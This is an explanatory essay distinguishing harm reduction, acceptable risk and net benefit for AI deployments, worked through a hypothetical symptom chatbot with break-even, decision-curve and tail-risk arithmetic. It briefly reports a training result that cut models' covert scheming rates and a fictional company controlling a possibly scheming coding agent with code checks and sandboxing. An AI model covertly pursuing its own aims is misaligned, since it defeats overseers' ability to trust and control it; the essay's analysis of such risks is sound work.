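# AI safety mitigations and the separate question of net benefit

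## What can a safety mitigation be said to show?

A safety mitigation is any measure that makes a harm from a system less likely or less severe. For example, AI developers remove dangerous material from training text, train models to refuse certain requests, screen the models' answers and restrict who may use them. They test these measures before a release and often publish the results. A good result shows that the system does less harm than it would without the measure. It does not show whether the remaining harm is tolerable, or whether the release does enough good to justify that harm.

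### Hazards, harms and mitigations

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has nearly the same ones. It defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use, where people in the real world can reach it.

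A user tells a medical advice chatbot that his chest feels tight, and the chatbot tells him how worried to be and where to go. The hazard is wrong advice, which leads to harm if the user is having a heart attack and delays getting help because the chatbot said he could wait until morning. The same advice may do no harm to a user who has only pulled a muscle.

Safety standards differ on what counts as harm. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, harm means physical injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows why the choice matters. Some robotaxis in San Francisco stopped when they could not handle a situation, which lowered the risk of a crash but sometimes blocked a fire engine. The city's emergency responders reported at least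 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Anyone who counts only crashes will see the stopping only as a benefit. Similarly, a developer who counts only the emergencies that the symptom chatbot misses will overlook the people it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts mitigations by where they act. Some limit what a model learns from its training data. Developers use keyword lists or automated classifiers to filter out material such as instructions for weapons, and the maker of the symptom chatbot might remove pages that promote quack cures. Filtering can also remove useful data, since the data on pathogens that could help an attacker also help a vaccine researcher. And a model can sometimes infer the removed information from harmless documents.

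Other mitigations screen what the model produces. A classifier, a second model trained to recognise unwanted content, can check each answer as the first model generates it and block bad ones, such as advice to rest for a user with signs of a stroke. A stricter classifier also blocks more good answers. The Forum gives medical questions as an example of what models decline when developers make them too cautious, and a symptom chatbot is meant to answer those questions.

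Developers can also control who uses a system. They may check users' identities, widen access in stages, or give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions. A health service could offer the symptom chatbot only to patients of clinics where a nurse follows up each conversation.

Safety engineers consider some safety measures more dependable than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the ranking in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. Filtering the training data comes closest to safe design, and a disclaimer under each answer that it is not medical advice would rank last. It is uncertain whether the ranking applies to AI. The paper cites early evidence that filtering can durably keep knowledge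 of complex scientific subjects out of a model but is much less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

A loss cap is a mitigation that limits how large a single loss can become, whatever its effect on ordinary losses. In sandboxing, for example, the developer runs a model in a closed environment with little network access and few permissions, so that the damage stays limited even if other safeguards fail. The maker of the symptom chatbot could cap losses by sending each update to one district first. The chatbot would give wrong advice just as often, but a faulty update would reach thousands of people instead of millions. An output classifier may do the opposite, catching most everyday errors without reducing the largest possible loss.

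The two effects need different evidence. A developer can measure the classifier's effect by counting bad answers with and without it, but the same count would show no benefit from the cap until the rare event happened. A cap on each loss also does not limit the total, because many small losses can add up to a large one.

### Three claims about a mitigated system

Mitigations rarely remove a hazard. The risk that remains once they are working is called residual risk. Feakins and colleagues note, for example, that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, however small. Work on mitigations can support three different claims, each based on a different comparison.

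A harm-reduction claim is that a system does less harm with a mitigation than without it. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, who used a training method to cut the rate at which models scheme, or covertly pursue aims of their own, from over 10% to under 1%. That is good evidence for a harm-reduction claim. Whether the remaining scheming is tolerable depends on what the model does in those cases and how often people run it, which the rate doesn't measure.

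In public health, "harm reduction" has an older and wider meaning. It is a policy of making a risky activity less dangerous for people who will continue it. Needle exchanges, for instance, give sterile syringes to people who inject drugs, without asking them to stop first, so that fewer of them catch HIV or hepatitis. Harm reduction in this sense is a strategy, whereas a harm-reduction claim is a statement about an effect, and may be true or false of a needle exchange or anything else. Most clients of a needle exchange would inject with or without it, so proof that infections fall is strong evidence that the exchange is worth having. The developer of a chatbot, however, could also choose not to release it, and comparing the chatbot with and without a filter leaves that option out.

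An acceptable-risk claim holds that residual risk lies below a stated limit. It needs an estimate of the risk, a limit that somebody has chosen and can defend, and a list of the risks it covers. Ten risks that each fall just under a limit may add up to more than anyone would have agreed to. Carmakers, according to Koopman and Widen, tend to examine hazards one by one and call a vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. Ziosi and colleagues find much the same habit in AI companies' safety frameworks, which often leave out the criteria for accepting the total risk or leave them implicit.

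A net-benefit claim holds that a deployment does more good than harm compared with a stated alternative. For the symptom chatbot, assessing this claim requires knowing how many users it sends to hospital in time and what those users would have done otherwise, such as ringing a nurse, searching the web or waiting. Testing the filter will not show either of these things. How much harm the filter must remove for the chatbot to do more good than harm depends on the size of those benefits.

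### How the claims come apart

Suppose a new filter halves the number of people whom the symptom chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home. The claim that the filter reduces harm is then true. But if the chatbot was missing a great many heart attacks, it still misses more than any sensible limit would allow. It may also do net harm, if its users would otherwise have phoned a nurse who misses fewer.

Suppose the developer tightens the filter until the chatbot answers every question with the phone number of the user's clinic, which the user already has. Residual risk is negligible and would fall below almost any limit. But the service costs money to run and leaves nobody better off, so the net-benefit claim is false even though the acceptable-risk claim is true.

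A system can have a net benefit and still pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose a much better chatbot gets thousands of people to hospital in time every year. Because the same model answers everyone, one faulty update could make it recommend the same dangerous dose to every user with a fever on the same night. If that failure is unlikely enough, the expected harm may be far smaller than the expected benefit, but a regulator could still reasonably refuse to take the risk. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a similar danger on the roads. If every car has the same computer driver, the whole fleet can learn together, but a defective update can also cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone can withdraw it.

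A good average can also hide who bears the harm. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cut road deaths by half, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They use this example to criticize the "positive risk balance", a test that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017, which requires automated driving to do less harm than human driving. They consider the test necessary but not sufficient for broad public acceptance. The test is narrower than a net-benefit claim because it compares only harms and leaves out a car's other benefits.

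A system can also be harmless or very useful while its mitigation has no effect, so neither property shows that the mitigation works. Evidence for one of these claims therefore cannot substitute for evidence for another.

However, safety separates cleanly from net benefit only where somebody has set the limit on risk without regard to the benefits, and many real limits are not set that way. ISO 26262 ties unreasonable risk to society's moral concepts, which leaves room for almost any consideration. British safety law uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, this means the person responsible may stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) traces the same issue through the drafting of the European Union's AI law. The Commission's draft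 had a narrow criterion, that risk be reduced as far as possible, while the Parliament's amendments appealed to what is reasonable. Drawing on the law of negligence and of medical devices, the paper argues that a standard of reasonableness makes weighing risks against benefits part of judging what is acceptable.

Under such a rule, an official who calls a risk acceptable has already made part of a net-benefit judgement, possibly without evidence about benefits. It may be only a part, because the British principle requires comparing the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it would remove, and a product that nobody needs could meet that requirement.

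### Safety cases and positive cases

Developers increasingly present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The method entered the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to aviation, defence and other fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

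A safety case normally supports a claim that a system's risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", and their example objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer in their sketch argues from inability, meaning that the system could not cause such an event even if it tried. Using the same kind of argument, the developer of the symptom chatbot might well prove that the chatbot cannot help anyone build a weapon, and so complete a sound safety case without addressing missed heart attacks or showing that the chatbot benefits anyone.

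The process around a safety case also focuses on risk. In the standard cycle that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation assesses a risk, mitigates it, assesses it again, and may release the product once the risk is acceptable. Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, treat the decision that a driverless car is ready for the road as fundamentally an assessment of the new deployment's residual risk. A developer can include benefit in a safety case's objectives, though people don't ordinarily use safety cases for that. UL 4600, for example, lets whoever writes the safety case largely define what "safe" means.

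Safety cases have critics even when they are used only to argue that a risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers rely too heavily on tests at release, whereas an aircraft maker would also justify the engineering decisions made throughout development. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, which is a serious weakness for a technology this new.

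The terms "affirmative" and "positive" can confuse readers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) uses "affirmative" for a developer's proactive case that its activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single joint effort to build human-level AI, uses it the same way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has its own "affirmative cases", which Ziosi and colleagues class among safety cases for partial or specific risks. A California bill quoted in *Safety Cases* (2024) would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that excludes hazardous capabilities. In all of these, the adjective means that the developer has to prove something, and what it has to prove is still a kind of safety. In "positive risk balance", however, "positive" describes the outcome of a comparison, and a casual reader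 could easily take it for a finding of overall benefit.

From here on, a positive case means the full argument for releasing a system, which consists of an acceptable-risk claim and a net-benefit claim, each with its own evidence. The maker of the symptom chatbot would have to estimate how many emergencies it misses and show that the number is below a defensible limit. The maker would also have to show that people who use the chatbot fare better than they would have without it.

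## How much must a mitigation reduce harm before a deployment does net good?

Whether people who use the symptom chatbot fare better than they would have without it depends on a handful of quantities, and the arithmetic that connects them is short. Let *B* be the benefit of the deployment before anyone adds a mitigation, and *H* the harm it would do in that state. The mitigation removes a share *e* of the harm, so (1 − *e*)*H* remains. It also destroys some benefit, *b*, for example when a filter refuses a question it should have answered or holds up the release, and it costs *c* to build and run. That gives:

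net value = *B* − *b* − *c* − (1 − *e*)*H*

All the terms must be in the same unit and cover the same number of uses. For the chatbot, the unit is years of healthy life per million uses. *B* and *H* include only changes from what would have happened otherwise, and it is hard to decide which alternative to assume. The formula also treats *H* as fixed, although a filter that makes people trust the chatbot more may change how much they use it.

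If the chatbot will be released anyway, the mitigation is worthwhile when *eH* exceeds *b* + *c*, but the deployment itself is worthwhile only when the whole expression is positive. The condition for the mitigation does not include *B*, so even a flawless test of a filter cannot establish whether the deployment is worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's benefit *B* is 40 healthy years per million uses and its harm *H* is 100. Its net value is −60 without a filter and −10 with a free filter that halves the harm. Anyone who runs the chatbot should install the filter, since it saves 50 healthy years per million uses, but people would be even better off without the chatbot.

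A deployment can also do net good even when its mitigation is not worth having. If *B* were 200, a filter that removed 10% of the harm and 15 units of benefit would lower the chatbot's net value from 100 to 95.

### Break-even effectiveness

Setting the net value to zero and solving for *e* gives the break-even effectiveness, the share of harm a mitigation must remove before benefits equal remaining harms:

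break-even *e* = 1 − (*B* − *b* − *c*)/*H*

For the chatbot, the required reduction is 1 − 40/100, or 60%. If the filter's refusals eliminate 10 units of benefit, it rises to 70%. Tightening a filter can therefore raise the reduction it must achieve. Suppose a filter removes 65% of the harm and refuses nothing useful, for a net value of +5. A stricter version removes 72% of the harm but also eliminates 10 units of benefit, so its net value is only +2.

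If the benefit left after *b* and *c* is larger than *H*, the break-even figure is negative, and the deployment does net good even if the mitigation removes no harm. If the mitigation uses up the whole benefit, as with the chatbot that answers every question with the clinic's phone number, the figure is 100% or more.

In the formula, *e* is the share of harm that a mitigation removes, but developers more often measure the share of incidents it prevents. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers that do 100 units of harm in total. Eighty are minor and do 0.25 units each, and the other 20 are serious and do 4 units each. A filter that catches every minor error and no serious one blocks 80% of the wrong answers but removes only 20% of the harm. Its developers could report 80%, well above the 60% break-even point, even though *e* is 20%, far below it.

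The harm that two mitigations remove together depends on how much their misses overlap. If each of two filters removes half of the harm on its own, together they remove 75% when their misses are unrelated, but only 50% when they miss the same cases. The chatbot's break-even point lies between these figures, so the developer has to test the filters together to find out whether deployment does net good.

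### Putting harms and benefits on one scale

Healthy years and money can't be added directly, so *c* must be converted. Health economists do this with net health benefit, which Stinnett and Mullahy (1998) proposed in *Net Health Benefits*. The analyst decides how much money society would pay for one unit of health, divides the extra cost of a treatment by that amount, and subtracts the result from the health gained. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* gives the same measure in money, as health gained times willingness to pay, minus cost. The right willingness to pay is usually unknown, so analysts repeat the analysis over a range of values.

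Suppose having a nurse review the chatbot's doubtful conversations costs $500,000 per million uses. At $50,000 per healthy year, *c* is 10 and the break-even effectiveness rises from 60% to 70%. At $100,000 per healthy year, it rises only to 65%.

Before this, analysts had mostly used a ratio, the cost per unit of health gained, and had tried to put confidence intervals around it. Ratios are hard to interpret when either part can be negative. A programme that saves $100,000 and adds ten healthy years has a ratio of −$10,000 per year, and so does one that costs $100,000 and loses ten healthy years, even though the first has a positive net health benefit and the second a negative one.

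Much of the chatbot's trade-off is between sending users to hospital unnecessarily and failing to send them in an emergency. An unnecessary trip wastes the user's time and perhaps leads to unneeded tests. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to order a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method for judging diagnostic tests and prediction models by the consequences of the decisions people make with them.

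The method starts from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would want the procedure. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule that treating a patient makes sense when the chance of disease times the gain from treating a sick person exceeds the chance of no disease times the loss from treating a healthy one. The threshold is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which in this example is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

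The odds at the threshold, *w*, then serve as an exchange rate between unnecessary procedures and cases found:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous tumour (the prevalence). A test catches 40% of the men with a tumour (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the men without one (its specificity). Among 100 men, it finds 4 of the 10 tumours and sends 9 of the 90 other men for an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, *w* is 1/9, so those 9 biopsies cancel one of the tumours found. The net benefit is 3 per 100 men, the same as finding three tumours with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone finds all 10 tumours but also leads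 to 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero.

The ranking changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies that equal one missed tumour | Net benefit of the test, per 100 men | Biopsy for everyone | Biopsy for no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | −12.5 | 0 |

Below a threshold of about 7%, a patient is better off skipping the test and having the biopsy. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because the test is right for 85 of the 100 men, while assuming that nobody has a tumour is right for 90 but finds no tumours.

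The calculation can also include the burden of the test itself, much as it includes *b* and *c*. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 50, the test's harm is 1/50, or 2 per 100 people, and the net benefit in the example falls from 3 to 1.

The maker of the symptom chatbot could do the same calculation, replacing tumours with emergencies and biopsies with hospital trips, and could include the nurse's phone line as another option. They would have to state openly how many wasted trips are worth one emergency caught. A developer who tunes a filter without doing this still chooses such a ratio, but in a way nobody else can see.

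### Loss caps

So far *H* has been an average. The value of a loss cap depends on which losses make up that average. Insurers have long had to calculate this, because their policies often have a maximum payment. *Chapter 5 Modeling Claim Severity*, from an online actuarial textbook, gives the formula. If *L* is the loss and *K* the cap, then:

expected loss with the cap = ∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, from 0 to *K*

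One way to see why is to divide every loss into one-unit slices, so that a loss of 3 fills the first three. The expected loss is the sum of the chances that a loss reaches each slice, and the cap removes every slice above *K*.

A deployment might have a benefit of 50 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000, perhaps through a faulty update that reaches every user at once. The expected loss is 100, so the net value is −50. If updates are released to one district at a time, capping the loss at 1,000, the expected loss falls to 10 and the net value rises to +40. A cap of 5,000 would break even.

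A second deployment has the same benefit and is certain to lose 100 through many small errors. Its expected loss is also 100 and its net value is also −50, but a cap of 1,000 has no effect because its losses never come near that amount. In the main formula, the cap's *e* is 90% for the first deployment and zero for the second. A filter that halved the chance of the faulty update in the first, or the small errors in the second, would bring that deployment's net value to zero.

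Staged release can fail to cap the loss, for example if an engineer skips it under pressure. If it failed one time in ten, the expected loss in the first deployment would be 19 instead of 10, and the net value would be +31.

An insurer's cap also differs from a safety cap because the policyholder still pays for any loss above the policy limit. A contract that limits a developer's liability similarly reduces the developer's expected loss but does not reduce the users' losses, so it contributes nothing to *e* in a calculation about society.

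Insurers can estimate the effect of a cap from past claims. The textbook uses 432 closed claims for car injuries in Boston, which averaged $6,906. By its figures, capping each claim at $1,000 would reduce the total to about 14% of the uncapped amount. A developer has no such record for an AI failure that has never happened, so both the 1% and the 10,000 are matters of judgement.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

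The two deployments have the same expected loss, but many people would object more to the small chance of losing 10,000. Finance has two standard measures for such cases. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines value at risk at the 99% level as the lowest amount that the loss has a 99% probability of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk is the average of the losses beyond that point, roughly the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends conditional value at risk to loss distributions with jumps, like those here.

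For the 1% chance of losing 10,000, value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because 99% of the time nothing is lost. Conditional value at risk is 10,000, or 1,000 with the cap. For the certain loss of 100, both measures are 100.

Value at risk can also be higher for two systems together than the sum of their separate figures, which is a defect in a measure used to set safety limits. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.8% chance of losing 10,000. Each has a value at risk of zero at the 99% level. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so the pair has a value at risk of 10,000. A regulator using this measure could approve each system separately and end up with a combination that fails the same test. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because the figure for two systems together never exceeds the sum of their separate figures.

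A decision maker can give extra weight to the worst outcomes by replacing the expected loss with a weighted average of the expected loss and the conditional value at risk. Suppose a regulator uses weights of 90% and 10%. The capped deployment then has a weighted loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, which exceeds its benefit of 50, so the regulator would reject it even though its expected net benefit is 40. The regulator would reject it at any weight on the conditional value at risk above about 4%.

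How much weight to give the expected loss depends partly on whether losses average out. A health service that runs hundreds of small, unrelated tools can reasonably rely on the expected loss, because bad luck with one tool tends to be offset by good luck with others. If every clinic uses the same model, there are no other tools to offset bad luck with it, so the expected loss is a poor guide to what will happen.

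### Deciding with rough numbers

Developers rarely know *B* or *H* exactly. In threshold analysis, they calculate where the net value changes sign and check whether the plausible range lies on one side of that point. If the chatbot's filter removes 70% of the harm and has no drawbacks, the deployment does net good whenever *B* exceeds 0.3*H*. If *B* is 40, *H* must be below about 133. People who think *H* is 80 and people who think it is 120 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates lead to the same decision.

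Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) work through an AI example in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but they compare harm with a limit and leave out benefits. They estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm attackers would do without AI. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's AI law, the developer would have to restrict access until effective exposure was about 1.5% of its level under public access. In the notation used here, *e* would have to be about 98.5%.

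The estimate's inputs are mostly illustrative guesses, and the whole estimate scales with a figure for global cybercrime of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As that figure rises across the range, the permitted exposure falls from about 7% to about 0.7%. Public access to such a model exceeds the limit throughout the range. Access for vetted users meets the limit at the low and central figures but is too close to call near the top.

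Anterola and colleagues warn that they measure gross harm, without subtracting the harm that defenders could prevent by using the same model to find and repair flaws. The total would fall to about $43 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the harm from low-skilled attackers, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of it. Both figures are still far above the limit. Neither would show that release does net harm, because the calculation leaves out the model's other uses.

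When the plausible range includes values on both sides of the threshold, further study may be worthwhile. Suppose the chatbot has a benefit of 40, a filter halves the harm, and the unfiltered harm *H* is equally likely to be 60 or 140. The net value is +10 in the good case and −30 in the bad one, for an average of −10, so the developer should not release it. A study that revealed the true *H* would let the developer release only in the good case, for an average of +5. The study is therefore worth up to 5 units per million uses, or 500 units if the developer expects 100 million uses. If *H* were equally likely to be 100 or 140, the net value would be negative in both cases, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision even though *H* was uncertain.

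Uncertainty alone is no reason to reject the option with the better average. Vickers and colleagues compare two bus routes home that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Someone in a hurry should take the faster route even if the difference is not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues think confidence intervals are useful mainly for deciding whether to do more research.

### Releases that cannot be undone

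Sometimes a developer can learn about a system's harm only by releasing it, and much then depends on whether the developer can withdraw it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a simple two-period model of this. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a system brings a benefit of 40 in each period, with an even chance that it also does damage of 100 in each. Full use in the first period reveals whether it does damage, and the expected value of that period is −10.

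If the developer can withdraw the system, the second period is worth 40 when the system proves harmless and zero when it does not, an average of +20. The total is +10, so release is worthwhile even though the first period averages −10. If nobody can withdraw the system, the second period also averages −10 and the total is −20. A mitigation that makes withdrawal possible can therefore make release worthwhile without preventing any harm in the first period.

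Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. With the same numbers, waiting one period would reveal whether the technology is dangerous without any loss, for a total of +20, which is higher than the total for immediate release even when withdrawal is possible. In their model, it is best to adopt a technology gradually and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. This is true even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes, because each early adopter may be stuck with the technology if the disaster comes.

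They also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly, because they assume its potential damage grows with its abilities. Gans objects that many harms show up only in real use, in which case people learn little by delaying. The symptom chatbot's maker can check its answers against old medical records before release, but can find out whether people follow the advice only by letting some people use it.

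### Harms that should not be traded

Under the net-value formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Many people reject that, at least for some harms. The people harmed may never have agreed to the risk. A gain in convenience for millions does nothing for the family of someone who died, and no later benefit can make up for a catastrophe that destroys a society. Leading AI companies used similar language in the 2024 Seoul commitments, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, when they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

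An analyst can respect this view by requiring both a positive net value and a residual risk within a fixed limit, as in a positive case. For an ordinary harm, the mitigation then has to meet the stricter requirement. If the limit on the chatbot's remaining harm is 20 units, the filter must remove at least 80% of the harm, which is more than the 60% needed to break even. If the limit is 50 units, removing 50% would satisfy it, but the filter must still remove more than 60% for the deployment to do net good.

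For rare disasters, the limit usually applies to the chance of a large loss. Suppose a regulator permits at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than 2,000. The deployment with a 1% chance of losing 10,000 exceeds that limit. Capping its loss at 4,000 would raise its net value to +10, but it would still exceed the limit. Capping the loss at 1,000 would meet the limit and keep the net value positive. The deployment with a certain loss of 100 meets the limit but should still not go ahead, because its net value is −50.

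The same mathematics works with the roles of benefit and harm reversed. Rockafellar and Uryasev choose the investment portfolio with the smallest tail losses among those that earn at least 1.1% a month on average. A regulator could likewise set a minimum benefit and look for the safest system that provides it.

Critics can reply that a fixed limit only hides the trade-off, which seems right as far as it goes. Whoever chose 2,000 instead of 4,000 gave up a deployment worth 10 units on average, and must have thought the extra safety was worth that loss. A limit of zero would forbid almost everything. Limits can still be useful, because a regulator who sets one in advance weighs harm against benefit before any developer has a finished product to defend and an optimistic estimate of *B* to support it.

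Hard limits can also be defended on net benefit alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who cannot tell how a company learns about its technology and knows that the company does not bear all the harm. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Taxes can fail if the regulator has misjudged what the company knows or wants, but under the cap the company can depart from the regulator's preferred path only by going slower. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for risky research: a fixed tax with a hard quota on experiments gives the best worst-case guarantee. Both results assume the regulator can observe how far the technology has spread and enforce the limit.

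## Compared with what is a deployment safer or better?

In the net-value formula, *B* and *H* are changes from a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened. The analyst chooses the baseline for each comparison, and the same system can do better than one baseline and worse than another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the symptom chatbot misses 150 emergencies per million uses with its filter and 300 without it. If the developer never released the chatbot, some users would call a nurse, others would search the web or wait, and 200 emergencies would be missed. If nurses answered all the same questions, they would miss 100. If rivals already offered similar chatbots, most users would turn to those and miss about 150.

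| Baseline | Emergencies missed | Effect of the filtered chatbot | Claim the comparison can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, no filter | 300 | 150 fewer | Harm reduction |
| No release | 200 | 50 fewer | Net benefit over leaving things as they are |
| A nurse for every question | 100 | 50 more | Net benefit over the best existing service (here the evidence is against it) |
| Rivals' similar chatbots | 150 | No change | Net benefit of adding one more chatbot |

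The last three comparisons could settle a net-benefit claim only if they also included unnecessary hospital trips and costs. Which of them matters depends on who is deciding. A software company that cannot hire nurses is choosing whether to release the chatbot. A health service that could spend the same money on the chatbot or on nurses should compare the two.

An acceptable-risk claim compares the 150 missed emergencies with a limit. If the limit is 120, the chatbot fails regardless of the baseline. But some limits apply only to added risk, which depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this kind of limit where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. The limit should apply to the absolute increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should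 include current AI systems, and if so, whether a company may include its own. Including its own could let a company use the risk from last year's release to justify the risk from this year's.

Benefits and harms also need to be measured against the same baseline. Suppose a chatbot brings 40 units of benefit and 50 units of harm compared with having no such chatbot, for a net value of −10. If similar chatbots would serve most of the same users anyway, releasing this one might add only 4 units of benefit and 5 of harm, for a net value of −1. A developer who used the first baseline for benefit and the second for harm would get 40 − 5, or +35, even though the release does net harm on either baseline.

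### Other ways to do the same job

Analysts often leave the best existing way of doing a task out of the comparison because of how someone first framed the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to develop software faster and more cheaply. The safety team has to show that the risk of injury is very low and that failures in the agent's code would cost less than $10 million. The team concentrates on the danger that the agent might scheme, and proposes checks on the code it writes and physical controls on the robots.

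RobotCorp wants higher productivity. As Barrett and colleagues point out, it could also get that by training its engineers, outsourcing work to a country with lower wages or buying better conventional tools. But RobotCorp asks only whether it can deploy coding agents safely, and even a complete answer to that question would support only an acceptable-risk claim.

Suppose the agent would save $5 million a year, its controls would cost $2 million and its errors would cause an expected $1 million of harm. The agent would then be worth $2 million a year compared with changing nothing. If better conventional tools would save $3 million and cost $500,000, they would be worth $2.5 million, so choosing the agent would leave RobotCorp $500,000 a year worse off. If the company could use both, it would need to compare the tools alone with the tools plus the agent.

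During the exercise, the team replaced the question of whether to deploy the coding agent with the question of whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The new question includes whether the benefits would sufficiently outweigh the costs, but it still concerns only the coding agent and leaves out alternatives to it. The method that Barrett and colleagues are testing could reveal this omission, because decision makers must generate alternatives and justify how they framed the decision.

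Comparing a deployment with an existing process requires data on both. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *MARIA* that the correct answers needed to score both systems are often unavailable, especially where people have long assumed that the old system is safe. A health service, for example, may never have counted the emergencies its nurses miss. Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers is unusual because the baseline is well recorded.

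### When the baseline is a competitor

Here, marginal risk means the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Many writers use the term more broadly, for added risk relative to any baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list other possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year and a company's own previous model. They consider the general approach sensible, partly because a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe. They worry that companies that use competitors' models as the baseline might weaken their own mitigations as a result. They found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly.

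Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has the most detailed procedure. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and mitigations compare with those of relevant competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

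The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordinarily approve these risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. These rules make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small marginal figure, but they do not set a total at which the company must stop. They also do not specify the baseline for the benefits, so a report could still contain the mistake that turned −10 into +35.

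Anthropic's position has changed considerably since 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The 2026 policy goes further and separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own.

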